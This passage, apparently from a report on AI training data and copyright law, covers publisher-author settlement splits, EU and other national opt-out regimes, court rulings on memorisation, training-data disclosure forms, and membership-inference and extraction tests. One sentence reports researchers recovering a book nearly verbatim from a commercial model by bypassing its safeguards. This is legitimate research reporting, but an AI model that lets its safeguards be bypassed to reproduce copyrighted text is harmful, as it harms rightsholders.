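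### How authors and publishers share the money

Publishers receive a share because the class includes everyone who owns the right to copy a listed book, and authors often transfer that right to their publisher. By default, the author and publisher split the money evenly for novels, general non-fiction and university press books. This follows a common clause in publishing contracts under which they share any money from a copyright lawsuit. Claimants can propose a different division if their contract provides for one.

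Authors who published their own books, or whose publishing rights have returned to them, can keep the whole $3,063 settlement payment. Other authors get half, about $1,530. An author who accepted HarperCollins's licence got $2,500 and had agreed to the use beforehand.

Many authors resent the split, since they wrote the books and earn much less than their publishers. Writer Beware points to Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list. Its half, at $1,500 per title, comes to about $21 million. One author quoted there complained that a publisher had failed to register three books, so the author would get nothing for them, and would still take half the money for the two it did register. Publishers argue that they own rights that Anthropic infringed. They also helped the administrator find authors, and more than 170 publishers supplied contact details.

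Textbooks have no default split between author and publisher because their contracts vary too much. Each claimant must state in good faith the percentage it is entitled to. *Macmillan Adjusts Anthropic Settlement Allocation to 50 Percent for Educational Works*, from the textbook authors' association TAA, reports that Macmillan changed its claim to half. If an author and a publisher can't agree, a court-appointed lawyer reads the contract and makes a final decision. Neither is paid for the book until they or the lawyer resolve the dispute.

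## Legal opt-outs and compulsory payment outside the United States

American judges decide whether a developer needed permission only after the copying has happened. Many other countries have no general fair use defence, so their legislators have to decide in advance which copying to allow. The European Union lets developers copy until a rightsholder objects, which gives robots.txt a legal force there that it lacks in American courts. A government committee in India has proposed a system in which rightsholders could not refuse but every commercial developer would have to pay.

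### Four legal designs

Japan and Singapore give developers the most freedom. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let anyone use a work for data analysis, or for any other purpose that doesn't involve enjoying what the work expresses, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for "computational data analysis", and a contract can't override that right. Site owners in both countries can still put pages behind a login and charge for entry, because these laws permit copying but don't require owners to provide access.

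British law requires permission for commercial training, because its exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. Under a compulsory licence, the law gives permission in place of the copyright holder, and the developer must pay.

| Design | Example | Who must act | Who gets paid | Who bears the cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use with few limits | Japan, Singapore | Site owners, by restricting access | Sites that can charge for access | Rightsholders, including those who object |
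| Free use unless reserved | European Union | Rightsholders, or platforms on their behalf | Those who refuse and then sell a licence | Rightsholders who never refuse |
| Permission required | Britain | Developers | Rightsholders who agree to a licence | Developers, who must leave the work out |
| Compulsory payment | India's proposal | Developers, by paying, and rightsholders, by claiming | Rightsholders who claim | Rightsholders who never claim |

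If the plumber who wrote the forum answer about the radiator valve took no action, a developer could train on the answer for free in Singapore or the European Union. In Britain, the developer would need the plumber's permission, although the plumber would be unlikely to sue. In India, the developer would pay into a fund, where the plumber's share would go unclaimed.

In *The Battle for Data*, a study funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that no system can fully satisfy both developers and data owners, because easier access for developers means less money for owners. Biga favours the European opt-out as a compromise and notes that copyright still applies to what a model produces, even where training is free. That helps a songwriter whose lyrics a chatbot might repeat, but it does little for the plumber, because a chatbot can explain how to free a valve in its own words.

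### The European rule

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines broadly as automated analysis of digital text and data. Article 3 lets research organisations mine anything they can lawfully access, and rightsholders can't opt out. Article 4 covers everyone else, including AI companies. If the home-repair forum were in Germany, a company that wanted its threads would have to take these steps:

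1. Check that it has lawful access. An open web page qualifies, but a pirate library doesn't.
2. Look for a reservation. Under Article 4(3), the rightsholder must have reserved the use expressly and "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content.
3. If there is no reservation, copy the pages and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.
4. If there is one, get permission or leave the pages out.

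Article 4 doesn't provide for any payment. A reservation only restores the rightsholder's ordinary right to refuse, and any fee depends on what the two sides can negotiate.

Lawenda notes that the directive stops contract terms from overriding the research exception but doesn't give Article 4 the same protection. The forum could therefore forbid mining in its terms and enforce that ban against its members, even if crawlers can't read the terms.

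Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union to keep a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting reservations of rights under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. The Act's explanatory recitals extend this duty to models trained elsewhere. This matters because copyright is territorial, so a French author may have no French copyright claim over copying on a server in Virginia. But the European Commission enforces the duty, and its fines don't go to authors.

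A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet the duty. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt and other established protocols, avoid recognised piracy sites, and not bypass paywalls. They also promise to take measures against infringing outputs and to accept complaints from rightsholders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

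Lawenda notes that the code disclaims any guarantee of compliance with copyright law and leaves other appropriate kinds of reservation in force. A developer that follows the code might therefore still infringe if its crawler obeys robots.txt but ignores a refusal in an HTTP header. The Commission consulted on acceptable protocols between December 2025 and January 2026 but hadn't published a list by October. AI companies may settle on a protocol first. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against training.

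### The Hamburg case on valid refusals

In the leading case on what form an opt-out must take, the stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion images paired with captions. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from an agency's website to check that the caption matched the image. The agency's terms prohibited automated downloading, but stated this only in ordinary language.

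Hamburg's regional court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. The judges added, without needing to decide the point, that a refusal written in ordinary language might count as machine-readable. Lawenda quotes the legal scholar João Quintais, who thinks this view contradicts the directive's recitals.

Kneschke lost his appeal in Hamburg's higher regional court in December 2025. The judges called the question disputed and said the requirement could be met with any technology, possibly including robots.txt and TDMRep. They held that software must be able to recognise and act on the refusal, and that Kneschke hadn't shown software could do this in 2021, when LAION made its copy.

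This approach lets the meaning of "machine-readable" change with the technology. A sentence that no crawler could interpret in 2021 may be a valid refusal in 2026, because language models now read such sentences easily. AI developers will find it harder to argue that their software can't understand a plainly worded refusal. But a crawler that uses a language model to read terms of service costs more to run than one that checks a line of robots.txt, and it could still misread a conditional clause.

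The Hamburg judges also treated the agency's terms as a refusal by Kneschke, the photographer and copyright owner, because the agency was acting as his licensee. A forum whose user agreement includes a licence could make a similar argument for its members. Shoptet, the shop platform behind most Czech opt-outs, has a harder case if it only supplies software and holds no licence to its merchants' texts. If judges rejected default opt-outs like Shoptet's, most of the opt-outs on Lawenda's Czech and Slovak lists could lose their legal effect.

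Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026 and will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

Courts elsewhere have disagreed about what form an opt-out must take. An Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt in a case about a search engine. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, reports that a Danish court accepted an opt-out written in a website's public policy.

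National laws also differ on the form an online refusal must take. German law recognises a refusal only in machine-readable form, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law sets no requirement of form. A written notice on the home-repair forum could therefore have a better chance of being recognised in Slovakia than in Germany, although both countries were implementing the same sentence of the directive. For now, the forum's safest course is to refuse training in robots.txt for all crawlers, repeat the refusal in the page's metadata and state it in the terms.

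### Whether a model contains copies

The mining exception covers copies that a developer makes for analysis, but it may not cover copies that remain in the finished model. Courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about such copies within a week of each other.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had produced recognisable lyrics in response to simple requests. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the memorised text counted as a copy. It found that Article 4 did not cover this copying, because keeping whole lyrics in a model goes beyond analysing them. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rejecting its argument that users were responsible. OpenAI's appeal was pending in July 2026, according to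 *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de.

That month GEMA won a second case in the same court, against the music generator Suno, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno admitted using "Forever Young" during development. The court barred Suno from copying the songs or training on them without consent, and ordered it to disclose its profits. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages, but laut.de says a final decision on damages is still pending. Suno can appeal.

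In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, whose image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it had no evidence of any training in Britain. It still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in November 2025. She accepted that software could be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers it learned in training, didn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over imitations of its watermark in some early images. In December it got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

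The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they rested on different evidence and different law. The Munich judges had evidence that the model could reproduce lyrics almost word for word, and inferred that it contained the text. Smith had no comparable evidence about particular photographs and was interpreting a British provision on imported goods. But the practical difference is large. Under Smith's reasoning, a company can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain without owing British photographers anything for the training. Under the Munich reasoning, the company would be liable in Germany for works that its model can reproduce, wherever it trained the model. The Munich reasoning wouldn't help the plumber unless the model had memorised the forum answer, which is unlikely for a text that appears only once or twice in the training data.

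### Like Company v. Google

The first generative AI case to reach the European Union's highest court began with an article from Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that runs a free local news site financed by advertising. The July 2023 article reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that the chatbot described a special pool 25 metres long, gave its exact volume and mentioned critics of the plan, none of which appeared in the article.

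The publisher Like Company sued in Budapest, and in April 2025 the Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Like Company relies on a right separate from copyright in the articles. Article 15 of the 2019 directive lets press publishers control how online services use their publications.

Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advises the judges on this case, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), he considers the two questions about training hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles and because training isn't an "online use" of a press publication. He nevertheless concludes that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works. In the full text, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that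 some of these views on hypothetical matters are provisional.

On live answers, Szpunar is more favourable to publishers. A chatbot that retrieves an article can infringe the publisher's right in either of two ways:

- It gets the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall or a technical block on scraping.
- Its answer repeats the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

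Anyone can still use the facts in an article, since the right protects the publisher's investment in the article and doesn't give the publisher a monopoly on the news. The company behind the chatbot is responsible for such copying if it is inherent in the company's business model, or if the company hasn't taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone have silently agreed to their use in chatbots.

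Like Company may still lose, because Szpunar doubts that its only example meets the test. The chatbot invented the dimensions of a pool, and this error helps Google because invented details don't repeat the publisher's wording. The opinion also gives publishers less than it may seem to, because a chatbot could answer most questions about Kozsó's plan with two sentences of fact, and few readers would then visit the site.

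The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who are deliberating and haven't set a date for judgment, but Cornelißen notes that they often follow such advice. If they do, European publishers who want to keep articles out of training will have to reserve their rights. They will also need technical barriers or evidence of copied wording to object to live answers.

*The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) identifies 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's reasoning, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. The criticism is fair because most publishers can't afford to block Google's crawler. Their weak bargaining position has encouraged proposals to make payment compulsory.

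### Proposals for payment

India has the most far-reaching proposal. In December 2025, a committee of its industry department recommended a mandatory licence covering all works that a developer can lawfully access, which rightsholders could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of the revenue from their AI products to a central body made up of organisations representing rightsholders, and a government-appointed committee would set the rate. Creators would have to register their works to be paid. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and asked for a text and data mining exception with an opt-out.

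Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would let rightsholders prohibit the use of their works, and the bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies. Commercial developers would have to disclose which works they used and pay for them. Research institutions, museums and libraries would be exempt under certain conditions. The bill would give creators a stronger legal position than India's scheme, but developers would have to deal with many more individual decisions.

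Australia ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining in October 2025. Its government asked an advisory group to consider whether to set up a paid collective licensing system or leave licensing voluntary. The argument continued through 2026, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports growing opposition to an AI copyright proposal in Australia.

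In December 2024, the British government proposed an opt-out exception like the European one as its preferred option. Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned against it, and only 3% of those who answered the government's online survey supported it. In March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option, so the existing requirement to get permission remains.

The European Parliament cannot propose legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. A study it commissioned in 2025 urged legislators to clarify or revise Article 4, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright Calls for Overhaul*. In a resolution of March 2026, the Parliament requested fair payment for creators, detailed disclosure of training data and a presumption that a developer had used a work if it failed to disclose its sources. It opposed a single flat-rate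 licence for all training. The scholars of the European Copyright Society had already suggested that the Commission examine "remuneration rights or other compensation mechanisms" (ECS, 2025).

European law may limit member states' power to compel payment on their own. On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar delivered an opinion on a Belgian law that requires online services to negotiate with press publishers under an authority's supervision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports that he accepts supervised negotiations and a duty to share the information needed to set a price. But he says publishers must remain able to refuse or to allow free use, and neither side can be forced to sign. On that view, Belgium couldn't adopt India's model for press articles without a change in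 European law.

The same opinion accepts, in principle, a right to payment that authors keep after transferring their other rights to a producer. Under Belgian law, authors cannot sell or waive this right, and collecting societies exercise it on their behalf. Applied to AI training, such a right would entitle authors to payment when a publisher sells an archive, whereas under ordinary licences the publisher can keep all the money. It wouldn't help people who write for a platform without pay unless the law also covered them.

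### The case for and against compulsory licences

A compulsory licence removes most of the cost of negotiating. One payment to a central fund could cover thousands of small forums that aren't worth a separate contract. Creators also wouldn't have to prove in court that a developer had copied their work, or wait years for judges to decide whether the copying was legal.

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) makes a different economic case for collective payment. In its model, creators are underpaid even when they hold strong individual copyrights and negotiation costs nothing. When there are few AI developers, each can pay too little to encourage the socially best amount of creative effort, because creators have nowhere else to sell. Developers in the model also prefer representative data, so the most original creators are underpaid the most. The paper proposes an intermediary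 that bargains for all creators and pays each according to what they contribute.

Their result supports collective bargaining more than compulsory licensing. An intermediary can demand a good price partly because it can withhold the works, while a compulsory licence removes that threat and lets officials set the price. The model also assumes that everyone has full information, including what each creator contributes, but no one can yet measure what one forum answer adds to a language model trained on trillions of words.

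Officials may set the wrong price or leave it unchanged for too long. American law has had a compulsory licence for recording songs since 1909, and the standard rate stayed at 9.1 cents a copy from 2006 to 2022 despite inflation. Setting a rate for AI training would be harder, because the technology changes every few months. Large AI companies and publishers would also lobby over the rate, and they could spend far more than forum users.

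Many authors care more about losing the right to refuse than about the price. A novelist may not want to help train a system that writes novels, whatever the fee. A support forum for people with addictions may object because its members wrote in confidence. Under a compulsory scheme, they could refuse only by taking the work offline or restricting access to it.

The money might not reach contributors either. Suppose a country charged 1% on $20 billion of AI revenue and divided the resulting $200 million equally among 10 trillion words of training text:

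$200,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000 = $0.00002 a word

The home-repair forum's 15 million words would earn $300, shared among all its members. The plumber's 300-word answer would earn 0.6 cents, less than the cost of sending the payment. A collecting society would probably set a minimum payout, and small contributors' money would then go to publishers and professional authors, or to administration. Paying more for better or rarer text would help some contributors, but somebody would have to judge the quality of billions of pages.

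Extended collective licences reduce the number of separate negotiations while still letting authors refuse. A society that represents many authors in a field negotiates a licence, and the law extends it to authors who aren't members unless they opt out. Nordic countries have used the system for decades in areas such as broadcasting and photocopying, and the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets other member states adopt it. Spain's government drafted such a scheme for AI training in late 2024 but withdrew it within months, after creators objected that a society could license their work without asking them.

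That objection would be stronger against India's plan, which has no opt-out. An extended licence is the better design for abandoned forums, old articles and other works whose owners will never negotiate, because developers must pay even when owners don't respond, and any owner can still refuse. It still needs a collecting society that can represent the people whose work it licenses. Songwriters have GEMA, but people who answer questions on online forums have no comparable society.

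## Finding out what a model was trained on

Authors can't easily use a right to refuse or be paid unless they know whether a developer used their work. An author who can't show that a developer used a text can't sue over it, and has little basis for naming a price or asking the developer to leave it out of the next model. The evidence is the text's provenance, the record of where it came from and the terms on which someone obtained it, but for most web text that record is incomplete long before training starts.

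### Where the record goes missing

Suppose a dataset maker removes near-duplicates and keeps another site's copy of the plumber's answer, with the wrong web address and no username. Software that strips out the page's menus may also remove the thread's title and date. Somebody else turns the answer into a question-and-answer pair and publishes it in a collection under a free licence that the plumber never granted. Another dataset maker then adds that collection to a larger one.

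Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) write in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* that information about licence, collection method and consent is often lost when data is copied. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 widely used collections back to their sources. Fine-tuning datasets contain worked examples that teach a trained model to follow instructions. Jia and colleagues report that more than 70% of these datasets had no licence listed, and that more than half of the listed licences were wrong.

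The same initiative published a larger audit in 2024, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, which covered nearly 4,000 public datasets. Fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content across all of them came from sources that restrict commercial use. A developer who checked only each dataset's own licence would miss most of those restrictions. Neither audit covers raw web crawls, where most pages have no licence to check.

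### The European summary

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to publish a summary of the training content of each new general-purpose model they offer in Europe. For models already on the market before that date, companies have until August 2027. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2026. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

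Developers must use a form set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It asks about sources and doesn't require a list of individual works, which the Commission thought would go beyond a "summary" and endanger trade secrets. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how a leading developer has filled it in:

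| Type of data | What the form requires | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link | Common Crawl, with no link or release date |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | All four kinds, but "Other" in place of yes or no |
| Other private data | Names, if publicly known, and a general description | No names; "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
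| Pages the developer crawled | Crawler names, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026, and types of site; no domains |
| Text and media made by AI | The names of models on the market and a description of any others | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |

Some of these answers are hard to reconcile with the form. A public dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of the public data of its kind. OpenAI reports using public datasets of images, audio and video but doesn't name any. That can be correct only if it used at least 34 of each kind, because with 33 or fewer, at least one would supply more than 3%. The crawling dates are also odd. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and introduced GPTBot in 2023, so either the dates describe the pages' age or some pages came from crawlers that OpenAI hasn't named.

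OpenAI says it also applies a site's robots.txt rules for GPTBot to public web datasets, when it has the rules for that site's domain. A forum that blocks GPTBot but admits CCBot may therefore be able to keep its threads out of OpenAI's training data, although nobody outside the company can check.

Large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The researchers scored the five documents on up to 242 points. The summary for the Swiss model family Apertus got 92.9% for transparency, while Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got 33.3%.

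Enforcement increased the number of summaries more than their detail. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Dublin group behind the January search, reports that no developer had named the websites it crawled. By early December, the group had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that it thought should have one but didn't (AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*). The group gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The grades depend on the group's own weighting, and a good grade can mean the developer had little to disclose. Bria AI, which trains its image generator only on licensed data, scores well partly because the form requires little information about licences.

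Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that hadn't published the form, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

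### Whether a site could find itself in a summary

The owner of the home-repair forum can't tell from OpenAI's summary whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on the forum's threads. Common Crawl's archive probably contains them, but each release contains a different sample of pages, and OpenAI doesn't say which releases it used.

A complete list of the top 10% of domains would help some owners. A developer that crawled five million domains would have to list 500,000. A forum with 15 million words would probably be among them because most sites are tiny, but a plumber's ten-page site would not. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the form doesn't make clear whether to count the top 10% separately for text, images and other media or for all of them together, so the size of the list is uncertain.

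The list also leaves out anything a developer took from Common Crawl, because the archive counts as a public dataset on the form. A developer that used the forum's threads can therefore fill in the form correctly and name only Common Crawl. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers answer when rightsholders ask whether an unlisted site was used.

The form requires few details about licensed data because, in the Commission's view, the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know what is in them. That reasoning works for a newspaper that sells its own articles, but forum users whose platform sold their posts aren't parties to the contract and may never see it. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) criticises the form for similar reasons. The federation had repeatedly asked for more detail.

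### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information (Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026)).

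Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law days before it took effect. Its complaint argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026 because xAI hadn't yet shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the law remains in force.

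*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, a group that supports the law, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply. But even full compliance would rarely answer the forum owner's question, because a developer can describe a dataset as public web pages, some of them copyrighted, without naming any site.

### Membership inference

Rightsholders can also test the model itself. A test called membership inference relies on the fact that models usually predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they weren't. The tester takes the probability the model gives to each word, based on the words before it, and calculates the average "surprise", or loss:

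loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(word | earlier words)

Here n is the number of words. A low loss suggests that the text was in the training data, but predictable writing also has a low loss. Almost any model would have a low loss on "Turn off the heating first", whether or not it was trained on the plumber's answer. The tester therefore needs comparable text that the model can't have been trained on.

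Researchers usually score these tests by the chance that a randomly chosen training text ranks above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on open models whose training data is public, and most barely beat guessing. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a method that takes much more computation because it involves training many comparison models. It still scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions.

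Some earlier tests had looked better because they compared old articles with new ones. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple methods, such as looking for recent dates, could beat those tests on the same benchmarks without using the model.

Testing many texts together gives stronger evidence than testing one. Suppose a test flags 5% of unseen threads and 15% of threads used in training. One flagged thread proves little, but if the forum has 1,000 threads, the owner would expect about 50 flags if the developer used none of them and 150 if it used them all. However, the owner can estimate the 5% rate only from unseen threads of the same kind and period. A newspaper might have unpublished drafts it could use for this, but a forum has none because it publishes everything its members write. Many commercial services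 also don't reveal the probabilities their models give to user-supplied text, so an outsider can't calculate the loss.

### Planted markers

A site owner can avoid the comparison problem by planting a random marker in advance. The owner generates 1,000 random codes, publishes one and keeps the other 999 secret. The owner can later test whether a model assigns the published code a higher probability than any of the secret ones. If the model was not trained on the published code, the chance of this is one in 1,000.

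Getting the model to memorize the code is difficult. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks*, could reliably detect random codes in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, if the codes appeared at least 90 times. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, hid invented sentences in the training data of a much smaller model and couldn't detect medium-length ones repeated 100 times. Detection of longer sentences repeated 1,000 times scored 0.75 on the same scale as the membership tests.

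The forum could put a code at the bottom of all 50,000 pages, but dataset makers remove repeated passages, as the *Olmo 3* developers did. If the code doesn't turn up in the model, the developer may have deleted only the code and kept the plumber's answer. A marker also can't detect copies made before the owner added it. Markers work much better for live answers, where Reddit's test post and the canary pages of Seiden and colleagues needed to appear only once.

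### Extracting memorised text

The most persuasive test is to make the model reproduce a passage too long and distinctive to guess. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by giving it short extracts from books and calculating how likely it was to continue them word for word. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, the model would produce the next 50 tokens at least half the time.

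For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.13%. Meta had copied Kadrey's books for training, so an author who relied on this test could easily conclude, wrongly, that their work had not been used. Models memorise mostly what they see many times, and fans have quoted Harry Potter all over the web, while the plumber's answer may have appeared only once.

Developers also train commercial models to refuse such requests. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4%. The lower figure may reflect better safeguards as much as different training data.

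Extracting a text from a model is strong evidence that the text was in its training data, but doesn't show where the developer got it. The same chapter could have come from a bought book, a pirate library or a fan's blog, and since Judge Alsup ruled against Anthropic over its pirated library, the source can decide a case.

### Discovery and leaks

The best evidence has come from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. When three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, they cited Books3, a collection of pirated books in a public dataset. Discovery then revealed downloads from two other pirate libraries, which the authors hadn't known about when they sued. Those downloads led to the $1.5 billion settlement.

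Meta disclosed less about its training data as its models improved. In its 2023 paper on the first Llama model, it named Books3 as a source. Five months later, it described the data for Llama 2 only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Messages that Meta had to produce in the Kadrey case showed that employees had downloaded books from Library Genesis and that one felt uneasy about doing so on a company laptop.

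Discovery is slow and expensive even for a large publisher. In November 2024, lawyers for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI provided. OpenAI's engineers then accidentally erased some of their work. Plaintiffs also need enough evidence to start a lawsuit before a judge will order a developer to produce more. Protective orders often prevent them from sharing what they find with other rightsholders.

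Sometimes the information leaks. The data-labelling company Surge AI reportedly created a spreadsheet of websites that contract workers should use or avoid when helping to fine-tune Claude. The spreadsheet stayed online in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider raised the matter (Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*). It listed more sites by name than the summaries that developers must now publish by law.

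### Why buyers want documented provenance

A developer can test whether text improves a model, but can't tell from the text whether the seller had the right to sell it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this legal opacity and argue that it makes buyers depend on brokers and other intermediaries. With a documented chain of permission, the buyer can check the seller's rights and has evidence to show a judge later.

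The Anthropic settlement shows that unlawful copies can be expensive, but not how much extra a buyer would pay for documented data. Published deals don't show this either. Of the 73 deals Jia and colleagues collected, 57 had no public price, and none lets us compare prices for the same data with and without documentation.

Paying contributors would require much more detailed records than avoiding lawsuits does. To give the plumber a share of a licence fee, a developer would have to keep the plumber's identity attached to the answer through copying, filtering and mixing with text from millions of other people. Jia and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, partly because developers may not want to reveal how they process their data. A newspaper can avoid most of this problem by supplying its articles directly, under a contract that covers them all.

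## What restrictions do to the supply of training data

Refusals can leave AI developers with less text, a different mix of text, or text that costs more. The amount of text lost has been small so far. The mix may change more, because reputable news sites refuse far more often than sites that spread misinformation. The extra cost falls mainly on developers who need new, specialised or private material.

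### How much text there is

The best-known estimates of when training text will run out come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out in 2026. In 2024, they revised the date to between 2026 and 2032. Fortune (2024) explained that developers had meanwhile learned to make better use of existing text, sometimes by training on it several times.

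The revised estimate starts from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's search index:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes of text ÷ 4 bytes per token = about 440 trillion tokens

After allowing for uncertainty in all three inputs, Villalobos and colleagues reached a central estimate of 510 trillion tokens, within a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then assumed that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but that repeating the good text has the same effect as having three to five times more of it. This gave a usable stock of around 300 trillion tokens.

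The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 58 trillion in 2026 and 332 trillion in 2028, the year by which the team's central forecast has developers using the whole stock. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI later forecast that developers could exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027. It doesn't expect an overall data shortage by 2030, because developers can also train on images, video and model-written text. New web pages won't change much about when public text runs out. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor in 2024 that the internet's data was growing by about 7% a year.

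Refusals have removed only a small part of this stock. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, found that sites refusing AI crawlers in January 2025 held 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large corpus of educational web pages. If developers lost 8% of all usable text while their training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, they would run out sooner by:

log(1 ÷ 0.92) ÷ log(2.4) = 0.095 years, or about five weeks

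If refusals removed 28% of the text, the share that Longpre's team found for C4's largest and best-maintained sources, the shortage of public text would arrive four and a half months sooner. Even losing half the text would bring it forward by less than ten months. The shortage would therefore come mainly from developers' growing demand, and publishers who refuse can't do much to hasten it. But this calculation assumes that every token is equally useful, and the refused pages may be better than average.

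### Training without the refused pages

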